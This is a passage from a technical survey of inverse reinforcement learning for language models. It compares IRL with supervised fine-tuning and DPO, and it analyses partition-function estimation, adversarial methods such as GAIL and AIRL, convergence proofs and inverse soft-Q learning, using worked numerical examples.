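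Li and colleagues present this as an advantage of IRL, because the policy keeps some probability on responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model but missing from the dataset. The advantage comes entirely from the limit on the reward. With $R = 10$, the third response has a probability of 0.9999, and without a limit the result approaches that of SFT.

### Why comparisons cancel the sum

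Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the rearranged formula for the reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both contain the same term $\beta \log Z$, because $Z$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

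$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

DPO treats the language model being trained as the optimal policy for some unstated reward and adjusts it until the implied differences in reward between responses fit the human preferences. Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the other by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in reward is 0.8, so the model predicts the human preference with a probability of 0.69. These calculations only require passes over existing text, so there are no rollouts and no inner solve. DPO takes about $8N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters, compared with $6N$ in SFT.

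If the reward is a separate model, the log-likelihood of a single demonstration contains $\log Z$, because there is no second response to subtract. Replacing $r(y)$ with DPO's expression for it cancels $\log Z$, along with every other term except $\log \pi(y)$, which is the SFT objective.

Developers can also create a second response by sampling one from the model and labelling it as worse. Sun and van der Schaar ran DPO this way, with GPT-4's answers as the preferred responses and the untrained model's answers as the rejected ones. Separate reward models trained on human preferences scored the results higher than those of DPO on the original human comparisons. The method needs only one generated response per prompt, but it compares the demonstration with that one response instead of using the demonstration's likelihood among all possible responses. The label is also wrong whenever the model's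 answer is just as good as the demonstration.

### When IRL reduces to SFT

The cancellation for a lone demonstration reflects the general fact that every policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference model is optimal for some reward. If the reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then $Z$ is the sum of $\pi(y)$ over all responses, which is 1, and the optimal policy is $\pi$ itself. So if the reward can be any function, finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable is the same as finding the policy that makes them most probable, which SFT does directly.

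The inner problem therefore matters only when something restricts the reward. This might be a limit on the reward's size, as in the three-response example, or a requirement that it be a weighted sum of a few features. Swamy and colleagues list this restriction among the main benefits of IRL, because a small class of rewards leaves only the policies that are optimal for some reward in that class. The condition is harder to check with neural networks. IRL and SFT have the same solutions if the rewards one network can represent correspond exactly to the policies the other can represent. Nobody designs the two networks to match exactly, but a very flexible reward network may restrict the policy very little.

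A method that Li and colleagues call implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) illustrates the equivalence. It trains a single language model and treats its log-probability ratio to the reference model as the reward. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(\tilde y)\big].$$

The second term looks like the costly part of the maximum-entropy gradient, and estimating it takes rollouts. But its exact value is always zero, because

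$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With fresh rollouts, this gradient is the SFT gradient plus sampling noise. In practice, Li and colleagues pass the difference between the two log-ratios through a log-sigmoid function, as DPO does, and reuse each batch of rollouts for many updates. Either change makes the gradient differ from SFT's by more than sampling noise. IRFT scored higher than SFT in most of their tests, but the maximum-likelihood objective can't explain the gain, since SFT has the same objective.

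SFT can also supply a reward without any inner solve. Sun and van der Schaar define the reward as the SFT model's log-probability of a response minus the original model's. With the original model as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for this reward is the SFT model. A smaller $\beta$ moves the optimal policy further in the direction that SFT changed the model.

They tested this reward by using it to pick the best of 50 responses to prompts that invite harmful answers. The chosen response beat the model's most predictable one 83.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.5 per cent for a separately trained reward model. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, so the two may be equally good. Computing the reward takes two passes through full language models, and they estimate that it needs two to three times as much memory as the trained reward model.

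### Cheap substitutes for the inner optimum

If the reward is restricted and the only data are demonstrations, a program still needs samples from $\pi^*$. It can get them without training a policy if the reward of a whole response lies between 0 and $R$. The program generates a response from the reference model, accepts it with probability $e^{(r(y)-R)/\beta}$, and otherwise tries again. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. Each accepted response takes at most $e^{R/\beta}$ attempts on average, regardless of response length or vocabulary size.

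Drawing exact samples this way can take less computation than RL when the reward's range $R$ is small relative to $\beta$. The worked example of an inner solve used 500 steps of 4,096 rollouts each, at $12N$ operations per token. At $R/\beta = 5$, drawing 4,096 exact samples takes at most 148 attempts each, at $4N$ operations per token to generate and score a response. That is about a tenth as many operations as the inner solve. At $R/\beta = 10$, it could take 15 times as many as the inner solve. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Sun and van der Schaar used for DPO, a reward range of only 1 reaches that ratio. If the reward is a sum over tokens, its range grows with the length of the response, and the method soon becomes impractical.

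Best-of-N sampling generates a fixed number of responses, $N$, and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 0 and 2, best-of-4 picks the third response 80 per cent of the time, close to the optimal policy's 79 per cent. But best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards. If the third reward were 0.1, best-of-4 would still pick that response 80 per cent of the time, whereas the optimal policy would pick it 36 per cent of the time. A reward update based on best-of-N would therefore contain no information about how large the rewards should be.

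Best-of-N is also slow when $N$ is large. Sun and van der Schaar report that it took 46 to 50 hours at $N = 1{,}000$ on two A6000 graphics processors, while a typical SFT or RLHF run took 10 to 12. They were evaluating finished reward models, not training them. If the evaluation covered all of their roughly 2,300 test prompts, a reward update on 64 prompts would take about 80 minutes at the same speed, and 1,000 updates would take nearly eight weeks. Later updates could take less time by reusing the same candidates and only scoring them again, because the model that generates them doesn't change.

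Much smaller values of $N$ gave most of the benefit in their tests. With the best of their trained reward models, the chosen response won 72 per cent of comparisons at $N = 5$, 82 per cent at $N = 30$ and 81 per cent at $N = 50$. With another reward model, trained to tell GPT-4's demonstrations from the original model's responses, the win rate fell from 40 per cent at $N = 2$ to 19 per cent at $N = 50$, probably because this reward model favoured superficial features of GPT-4's style. A nested method needs an inner search thorough enough to expose such failures.

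A program can keep the size of the rewards by replacing the sum over all responses with a sum over a short list. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar to learn rewards for mathematical reasoning and coding. It samples several responses from the current policy, weights each by $e^{r(y)}/\pi(y)$, and rescales the weights to sum to 1 within the batch. The weights correct for the policy not being optimal for the current reward. If it were optimal, they would all be equal.

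The correction is unreliable when the policy is far from optimal. If two long responses have equal rewards but log-probabilities of −150 and −200, the second has $e^{50}$ times the weight of the first, so the average depends almost entirely on the second. Reweighting also can't account for good responses missing from the batch. Wu and colleagues limit the problem by continuing to train the policy along with the reward, so they still need rollouts and policy updates.

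*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the partition function by extending Ng and Russell's linear-programming approach. The method requires that the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the next state never exceed the value of the current state. If this holds everywhere, the value of the starting state is an upper limit on the total discounted reward any policy can obtain, so the method doesn't need to find the best policy. On text, it can check the condition only for tokens that appear in the dataset, which leaves out almost all possible continuations at each position.

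Kim and colleagues tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool. The learned scores ranked the correct response above one with a single wrong tool 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a maximum-entropy baseline that took about as long to train. The test favours a method designed for flawed demonstrators, and they did not run the policy optimization that would have shown whether a model could exploit the unchecked continuations.

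## Did adversarial methods remove the inner loop?

Adversarial methods no longer solve the inner RL problem fully before each reward update, but they still need rollouts. They take about one policy step per reward update, so a whole run on a control task needs roughly as many samples as one ordinary RL run. But each reward update relies on a policy that is not yet optimal, which can make training unstable and the learned reward wrong.

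### Estimating the partition function with an improving policy

The first step towards these methods was to reverse the nesting. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel run a single policy search and update the reward inside it. The maximum-entropy gradient needs an average over the soft optimal policy, which they don't have, so they draw trajectories from the current policy $q$ and give each one a weight:

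$$w_j = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}, \qquad \nabla L(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big] - \frac{\sum_j w_j \nabla R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

This is importance sampling. A trajectory counts for more if the reward favours it and the policy seldom produces it. The average weight is also an estimate of the partition function. The algorithm repeats three steps:

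1. Run the current policy a few times and add the results to all the earlier samples.
2. Take gradient steps on the reward, using the demonstrations and the weighted samples.
3. Improve the policy for the new reward, with a limit on how far it can move.

The weights have the same form as rePIRL's and become less reliable in the same way when the policy is far from soft optimal. If the logarithm of the weight picks up an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step, then over 100 steps, weighted samples are as informative as about 37 per cent as many unweighted ones. Over 1,000 steps, it takes about 22,000 weighted samples to match one unweighted sample, so a batch of 4,096 responses of 1,000 tokens would be almost useless, even though the error at each token is small.

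The estimate can also fail if the samples miss the demonstrated behaviour altogether. Reward updates can then raise the reward of the demonstrations without raising the estimated partition function, so the estimated likelihood grows without limit. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often with small batches. They prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the samples, which required estimating the demonstrations' probability under the expert's unknown policy.

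In a test on a simple simulated system with a known distribution of trajectories, the method with the weights came close to both the average trajectory and the spread around it. Without the weights, it found a similar average but greatly overestimated the spread. When the policy step omitted the entropy bonus, the spread fell to zero.

On a real robot, the method learned to place a plate in a rack from 90 sampled motions and 20 to 30 human demonstrations. In a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the policy trained alongside the reward got 84.7 per cent of the almonds in, but a new policy trained on the finished reward got only 34 per cent. Finn and colleagues explain that the reward is accurate only near the trajectories sampled during training, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. That avoids a later RL run but does not help a developer who wants a reward for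 training other models.

### GAIL and the matching of distributions

Many people use IRL to get a policy and don't need the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked what policy results from learning a reward with IRL and then optimizing it with RL, and whether an algorithm could find that policy directly.

Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action:

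$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s) \sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Ho and Ermon prove that running IRL and then RL, with an entropy bonus, produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The IRL method's penalty on extreme rewards determines how closeness is measured. With no penalty, the two measures match exactly. In that case, the rewards act as Lagrange multipliers on the differences between the measures, and a classical IRL method repeatedly finds the best policy for fixed rewards and then adjusts the rewards.

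Exact matching is a poor goal with limited data, since it forbids every action missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that leads to a smoother comparison, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a classifier can estimate. Their method, GAIL, seeks a policy $\pi$ and a discriminator $D$ that solve

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

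Here $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the policy and not from the expert. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Sample trajectories from the current policy.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, to separate these trajectories from the demonstrations.
3. Take one policy step with the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is higher for pairs that look like the expert's.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same scheme, training an image generator against a classifier that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. The policy step uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, to keep a noisy gradient from ruining it.

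In text generation, a state is a prefix and an action is the next token, so matching occupancy measures means matching the expert's distribution over responses. SFT has the same target but penalizes a model differently for missing it. SFT penalizes a model heavily for giving a demonstrated response very little probability, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit, so no single omission can dominate the loss.

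### Samples and savings

GAIL needed few demonstrations but many rollouts. For each of four simulated robots, Ho and Ermon ran 500 iterations with 50,000 state-action pairs per iteration, or 25 million pairs in total. A simulated humanoid took 1,500 iterations and 75 million pairs. Trained on 80 short demonstrations of the humanoid, GAIL scored 10,201 and behaviour cloning scored 1,397, compared with 9,575 for the expert.

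The comparison of GAIL with behaviour cloning favoured GAIL more than it appears to. According to later researchers who copied the set-up, it keeps only every twentieth step of each expert trajectory to make the task more difficult, and cloning is competitive with GAIL on full trajectories. Demonstrations for language models include every token, so they resemble full trajectories in this respect.

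Ho and Ermon report that GAIL used about as many samples as TRPO needed to train the experts on the true reward. In the cost formula, M falls to 1 and K rises to the number of policy steps in an ordinary RL run, so learning the reward and the policy together takes about as much sampling as one inner solve.

If alternating updates carried over to text, they would save most of the computation in the earlier example with 7-billion-parameter models. Five hundred alternating updates would take $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, as many as two inner solves, and half of those operations would be for the reward steps. A full solve for each of 500 updates would take $8.6 \times 10^{22}$, or 250 times as many. Even if alternation needed eight times as many reward updates, it would take about a thirtieth of the nested total.

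We can't infer from the control results how many updates a language model would need. Twenty-five million state-action pairs correspond to 25,000 responses of 1,000 tokens, or about six policy steps in that example. But the ant's policy network had around 22,000 weights and started from random values, so neither its sample count nor its computation per sample can be used to estimate those of a model with 7 billion parameters.

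### AIRL and a reward that can be reused

GAIL does not leave a usable reward behind. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so every action earns the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the alternating scheme but built the discriminator differently. Their method, AIRL, uses

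$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)},$$

where $D$ is now the probability that the pair came from the expert. The program computes $\pi(a|s)$ from the policy and trains only $f$. The idea goes back to *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), which proves that a sample-based form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a GAN whose discriminator receives the generator's own probabilities. Language models suit this scheme, because they compute a probability for every token they produce.

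Suppose an expert gives response A to a prompt 80 per cent of the time and response B otherwise. The table shows the best discriminator of each kind for two policies.

| | Policy gives A half the time | Policy matches the expert |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL reward for A | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| GAIL reward for B | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| AIRL's $f$ for A | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| AIRL's $f$ for B | −1.61 | −1.61 |

GAIL stops assigning A a higher reward as the policy improves, while AIRL continues to do so. But the values of $f$ are just the expert's log-probabilities, $\log 0.8$ and $\log 0.2$. SFT would give the same result without rollouts, as it would for any unrestricted reward.

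Fu and colleagues had a different objection to this reward. It tells a robot which actions the expert would take, and those may be wrong if the robot or its surroundings change. They therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ can absorb the advantage of being in a good position, leaving $g$ as the reward. Fu et al. prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states meet a condition described below. To test this, they learned a reward from a simulated ant and used it to train a new policy for an ant with two legs disabled. The policy scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, scored −59.

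This result has limited relevance to text. The split guards against changes in transitions, which a language model doesn't face. The proof also doesn't apply, because it requires chains of links between all states, where two states are linked if a single earlier state can lead to both. In text, each prefix has exactly one predecessor, so two prefixes are linked only if they differ in just their last token. Reward can then move from all the continuations of a prefix to the prefix itself without changing the optimal policy. This makes no difference to a developer who only wants to optimize text, but it matters to one who wants to know which token earned the reward.

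AIRL's record on control tasks is mixed. Fu and colleagues found that AIRL performed about as well as GAIL on four tasks. They also tested a version that scores whole trajectories, but it failed on all but the simplest task because its discriminator overfitted. Zeng and colleagues later left AIRL out of their main comparison because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning.

### Reusing old rollouts

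GAIL discards its rollouts after each iteration. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, report that replacing TRPO with PPO cut the number of samples needed for one task from 25 million to about 10 million, which they still considered far too many for a real robot. Their method stores every transition and trains both the policy and the discriminator on samples of the stored transitions. It needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment on average.

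The stored samples come from a mixture of old policies, so a correct update would need importance weights. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out because they are hard to estimate, and found that training worked well anyway. *Guided Cost Learning* reached the opposite conclusion, but the two had different goals. Kostrikov and colleagues wanted a policy that performs well, whereas *Guided Cost Learning* checked whether the method recovered the expert's whole distribution, including its spread, which is the stricter test that a learned reward needs.

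Cutting sampling tenfold would save less on a language model than it does on a robot. If sampling takes two thirds of the time and the number of updates stays the same, the total time falls by 60 per cent.

Kostrikov and colleagues also found that the form of the reward can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. GAIL's reward is always positive, so a policy collects more reward by delaying the end of an episode. In their example, an expert reaches a goal in two steps, while a policy that goes back once and repeats the first step takes four. With the best discriminator, the reward is 0.69 for the first step, 1.10 for the last and almost zero for going back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes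 the policy's behaviour, so agents learn to end the episode quickly.

On text, the first bias would favour long responses and the second short ones. Kostrikov and colleagues removed both biases by learning a separate reward for the state after the end of an episode. Scoring each complete response once would also stop reward from building up with every token.

### When the policy lags behind the reward

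All these methods update the reward using a policy that has only partly adapted to it. For example, suppose the expert gives response A 80 per cent of the time and the reward is a single number $r$, the advantage of A over B. The soft optimal policy then gives A with probability $1/(1+e^{-r})$, so the correct value of $r$ is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Each reward update adds 0.8 minus the policy's current probability of A.

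If the program trains the policy fully before each update, $r$ rises steadily and comes within 1 per cent of 1.39 after about 25 updates. Suppose instead that the program takes one policy step per update, and that each step closes a tenth of the gap between the policy's log-odds and $r$. The policy gives A too rarely at first, so the updates keep raising $r$ past the correct value to a peak of 2.27 after 14 updates. At that point the policy gives A 79 per cent of the time, almost exactly like the expert, so a developer might well stop. But a new policy trained fully on this reward would give A 91 per cent of the time.

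In this example the oscillation dies away if training continues, and smaller reward steps avoid it. With steps a tenth of the size, $r$ approaches 1.39 from below but takes about 200 updates to come within 1 per cent. A full solve to the same precision takes 44 policy steps, so the nested method uses about 1,100 policy steps in total, compared with about 200 for the alternating method with smaller reward steps. M falls by a factor of 44 and K rises by a factor of eight, so the saving is about fivefold.

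### What the convergence proof covers

The two-timescale method of Zeng and colleagues handles the lag in the same way, with small reward steps. Their proof bounds the largest error in the soft Q-function, which compares the values under the current policy with those under the optimal one:

$$\text{error}_k \le \gamma\, \text{error}_{k-1} + 2 L_q \|\theta_k - \theta_{k-1}\|.$$

Each policy step multiplies the existing error by $\gamma$, and each reward update adds new error in proportion to the size of the update. The constant $L_q$ limits how fast the optimal values change with the reward parameters. If each update can shift those values by 0.001 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error can settle as high as 0.2, and the log-probability of an action can be off by as much as 0.4. Halving the reward step halves both bounds.

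This bound leads to their guarantee of order $1/\epsilon^2$ updates, where $\epsilon$ limits both the average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient. Halving the typical size of the gradient therefore takes 16 times as many updates. Ordinary stochastic gradient methods have the same rate on problems of this kind, even with unbiased gradients. So in theory, taking only one policy step per update changes the constants, which may be large, but not the rate.

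The guarantee is for a stationary point, where the likelihood has stopped improving. It is a global optimum if the reward is linear in known features, but a neural-network reward may settle on a poor solution. The proof also makes several assumptions:

- The reward changes smoothly with its parameters, and its gradient is bounded.
- Under every policy, the process can get from any state to any other and quickly forgets where it started. A text that only grows never returns to an earlier prefix, so text generation qualifies only if each finished response leads to a new prompt.
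- The program computes the soft Q-function of the current policy exactly, for every state and action.

The last assumption can't be met for text or for most robots. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced the exact policy step with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard deep RL algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover this replacement, but the results were still good. With a single demonstration of a walking robot, their method scored 4,505, compared with 1,113 for GAIL and 5,344 for the expert. They didn't compare it with a fully nested method, so the experiments don't show how much alternation reduces accuracy.

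### The minimax form for language models

Li and colleagues carried this approach over to language models. General methods for nested optimization problems use second derivatives, which are far too expensive for a language model. Li and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood IRL with a KL penalty is equivalent to

$$\max_\theta \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\right],$$

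where $y$ is a demonstrated response and $\tilde y$ a rollout from $\pi$. The step is short. A demonstration's log-likelihood contains $-\log Z$, and $\log Z$ is the highest value of the KL-regularized objective, divided by $\beta$. Writing out that maximum, with its sign reversed, gives the minimum over $\pi$.

The result is an adversarial game in which the reward is trained to widen the gap between demonstrations and rollouts, and the policy is trained to narrow it. Both updates require only ordinary gradients. For a fixed reward, however, minimizing over $\pi$ is the same RL problem as before. The reformulation justifies alternating between reward and policy updates, but it doesn't make either subproblem easier.

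Their algorithm, reward-learning fine-tuning, works in rounds. Each round samples responses from the current policy, makes many reward updates with them, and then sets the policy to the optimum for the new reward. With $T$ rounds of $S$ reward updates each, the squared gradient falls to the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{TS}} + \frac{1}{T}.$$

Many reward updates can therefore share one solve, but they can't replace further rounds. Ignoring constants, with ten rounds of 100 updates each, the first term is 0.03 and the second is 0.1. More updates per round would reduce only the first term.

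Li and colleagues ran a single round in their experiments, training a 1-billion-parameter reward model on the whole dataset and then optimizing a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against it. With one round, the second term stays at 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for this run. The procedure is RLHF with the starting model's responses used as the rejected ones, and it takes a similar amount of compute. The policy scored better than SFT, but the scores came from a reward model that had also been used to select the 10,000 demonstrations.

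They did vary the number of rounds for their other method, IRFT, which uses one model as both policy and reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model and four passes through the data, the average score on six benchmarks was 61.02 with two rounds of fresh rollouts, 61.03 with ten and 60.25 with sixteen. The starting model scored 59.48. More frequent sampling made little difference here, so samples from a somewhat outdated policy may be good enough, at least when the model changes little during training.

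### Adversarial text generation before 2022

Researchers had tried adversarial training on text long before this, with much smaller models. An image GAN passes gradients from the discriminator through the image into the generator, which is impossible with text because each token is a discrete choice. *SeqGAN* (Yu et al., 2017) therefore treated the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as its reward.

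The discriminator could score only finished texts. To estimate how much each token contributed, SeqGAN completed every prefix several times and averaged the scores. With 16 completions per prefix, a 20-token text requires generating about 150 times as many tokens as the text itself contains. In the main test, a small recurrent network learned to imitate 10,000 artificial sequences of that length. Adversarial training improved its test score from 9.04 to 8.74 (lower is better).

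Shi, Chen and colleagues applied IRL itself to text generation in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They learned a reward for every token, which was meant to give the generator more frequent feedback, and added an entropy bonus meant to stop it from repeating a few safe sentences. They estimated the partition function with importance weights, as in guided cost learning. On image captions and film reviews, they reported better quality and more variety than earlier adversarial models achieved.

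*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), by Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, cast doubt on this line of work. A language model's temperature controls how strongly it favours its most probable tokens, so lowering it gives better but less varied text. Earlier studies had mostly compared models at a single temperature. When Caccia and colleagues varied it, models trained by maximum likelihood matched or beat the GANs, including SeqGAN, at every level of variety. The adversarial stage had therefore used a great deal of sampling for a gain that changing the temperature could provide without further training.

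Defenders of adversarial training reply that pretrained models changed the problem. Early generators had little initial training on language, and a discriminator could tell their text from human writing so easily that its score did little to guide their training. Ho and Ermon had already expected GAIL to learn much faster from a policy initialized by behaviour cloning. In *TextGAIL* (2020), Wu, Li and Yu applied a similar idea to the smallest version of GPT-2 (about 120 million parameters), with a pretrained discriminator of similar size. They fine-tuned the generator on the demonstrations, then trained it with PPO, and reported better quality and variety than maximum likelihood alone on tasks such as writing story endings.

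A good starting point shortens the policy search, and it should also reduce the lag, since the policy begins close to the expert's. But it strengthens the SFT baseline just as much, and every update still has to wait for new text. When researchers later ran GAIL on the much larger T5 and PaLM 2 models, slow sampling and unstable training were still problems.

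## Did inverse soft-Q learning remove it?

Inverse soft-Q learning removes the inner solve from training because it searches over soft Q-functions, each of which determines the optimal policy for some reward. On a language model, the offline version also needs no rollouts and takes about as much computation as SFT. But demonstrations barely constrain the reward for responses they don't include, and training a new policy on the learned reward still takes a full RL run.

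### One function for the policy and the reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the general problem behind GAIL:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's discounted entropy and $\psi$ is a penalty on extreme rewards. The minimization over $\pi$ is the inner solve.

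As in maximum-entropy IRL, a soft Q-function determines its optimal policy through a softmax, $\pi_Q(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$, where $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Computing $Q$ from a reward takes many sweeps of the soft Bellman recursion, but rearranging the recursion gives the reward from $Q$ in one step:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Garg and colleagues prove that this correspondence is one-to-one. Every $Q$ belongs to exactly one reward, and $\pi_Q$ is the optimal policy for that reward. A program can therefore adjust $Q$ and compute the reward and policy from it, without solving for the policy of a given reward. ValueWalk, the Bayesian sampler, also works from $Q$ to the reward, but with ordinary optimal values. *RIZE* (2025) traces the representation of rewards through Q-functions to work by Piot and colleagues in 2014.

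Inverse soft-Q learning avoids the inner solve only if any reward is allowed. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of a few features, most Q-functions correspond to rewards that can't be written in that form. Finding the Q-functions whose rewards can be requires solving the Bellman equation for each set of weights, which brings back the inner solve.

### Replacing the policy's trajectories with the expert's

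One term in the objective still seems to need rollouts, namely the policy's expected reward plus its entropy. At each step, the entropy contributes $-\log \pi_Q(a|s)$, which equals $V(s) - Q(s,a)$. Adding the reward $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ leaves $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$. Along a trajectory, these differences telescope:

$$\big[V(s_0) - \gamma V(s_1)\big] + \gamma\big[V(s_1) - \gamma V(s_2)\big] + \dots = V(s_0).$$

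Every term cancels except the value of the starting state, whichever actions the trajectory contains. The expert's trajectories therefore give the same result as the policy's if both start from the same states. For a language model they do, because both start from the same prompts. With random transitions, the results are equal on average.

A program could also compute $V(s_0)$ directly from the starting states. Garg and colleagues found that this led to overfitting, so their offline version averages $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ over the demonstrations. With a penalty of $c$ times the squared reward on the expert's data, the objective becomes

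$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[r_Q(s,a) - \big(V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big) - c\, r_Q(s,a)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\log \pi_Q(a|s) - c\, r_Q(s,a)^2\Big].$$

The two copies of $\gamma V(s')$ cancel, and $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the log-probability of the demonstrated action. This leaves the SFT objective minus a penalty on the size of the implied rewards.

Inverse soft-Q learning replaces the original max-min problem over a reward and a policy with maximization over a single function, $Q$. Garg and colleagues prove that their objective is concave in $Q$, so it has no poor local optima when $Q$ is a table with a separate value for each state and action, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a $Q$ represented by a neural network.

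When a robot's actions are continuous, the sum in $V$ becomes an integral that a program can't compute exactly. Garg and colleagues then train a separate policy network and alternate between updating it and updating $Q$, using rollouts from the policy. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, this version scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. Atari games have few actions, so they don't need a separate policy network. IQ-Learn converged on them in about 300,000 steps, whereas ordinary Q-learning methods need more than a million.

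### From logits to rewards

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits serve as $Q$, then $V$ is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials over the vocabulary, which the softmax already computes.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long, with $\gamma = 1$ and a value of 0 after the last token.

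| Text so far | Logits of A, B | Value | Probabilities of A, B | Rewards of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2, 1 | 2.313 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.687, 0.307 |
| Prompt, A | 0, 1 | 1.313 | 0.269, 0.731 | 0, 1 |
| Prompt, B | 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The reward of A after the prompt, for example, is its logit minus the value of the text it leads to, or $2 - 1.313 = 0.687$. If the demonstration is AB, one forward pass over it gives the logits in the first two rows, which are enough to compute the rewards of both demonstrated tokens. Computing the reward of starting with B requires the third row, which takes a separate evaluation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, finding the reward of every next token at one position would take 50,000 evaluations. Training avoids this because it uses only the rewards of demonstrated tokens.

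The total reward of AB is 1.687, and its log-probability is $-0.627$. The difference is 2.313, the value of the prompt. The same holds for every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ when $\gamma = 1$:

$$\sum_t r_Q(s_t,a_t) = \log \pi_Q(y|x) + V(x).$$

So the reward ranks responses to the same prompt in the same order as the model's log-probability does. The prompt's value equals $\log Z$, the logarithm of the partition function. The program can compute $\log Z$ from the logits at the prompt because the reward is defined to fit those logits.

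The rewards of individual tokens are less well determined. Adding 5 to both logits after A changes no probability, but it raises the value after A to 6.313. The reward of the first token then falls to $-4.313$ and that of the second rises to 6, while the total for AB stays at 1.687. Such shifts don't change the SFT loss, so the logits of a model trained by SFT may contain offsets of any size.

### SFT with a penalty

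Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same form from another direction. They begin by minimizing the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures, minus $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy. After the change of variables and the telescoping step, each demonstrated token contributes $r^2/4 - \lambda \log \pi$. Dividing by $\lambda$, measuring rewards in the same units as the logits, and absorbing the factor of 4 gives the loss

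$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[-\log \pi(a|s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the SFT loss. The expression inside the square is the implied reward, because $\log \pi(a|s) + V(s)$ is $Q(s,a)$. RL researchers call such a gap between successive values a temporal-difference error. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the squared term and leaves only the SFT loss.

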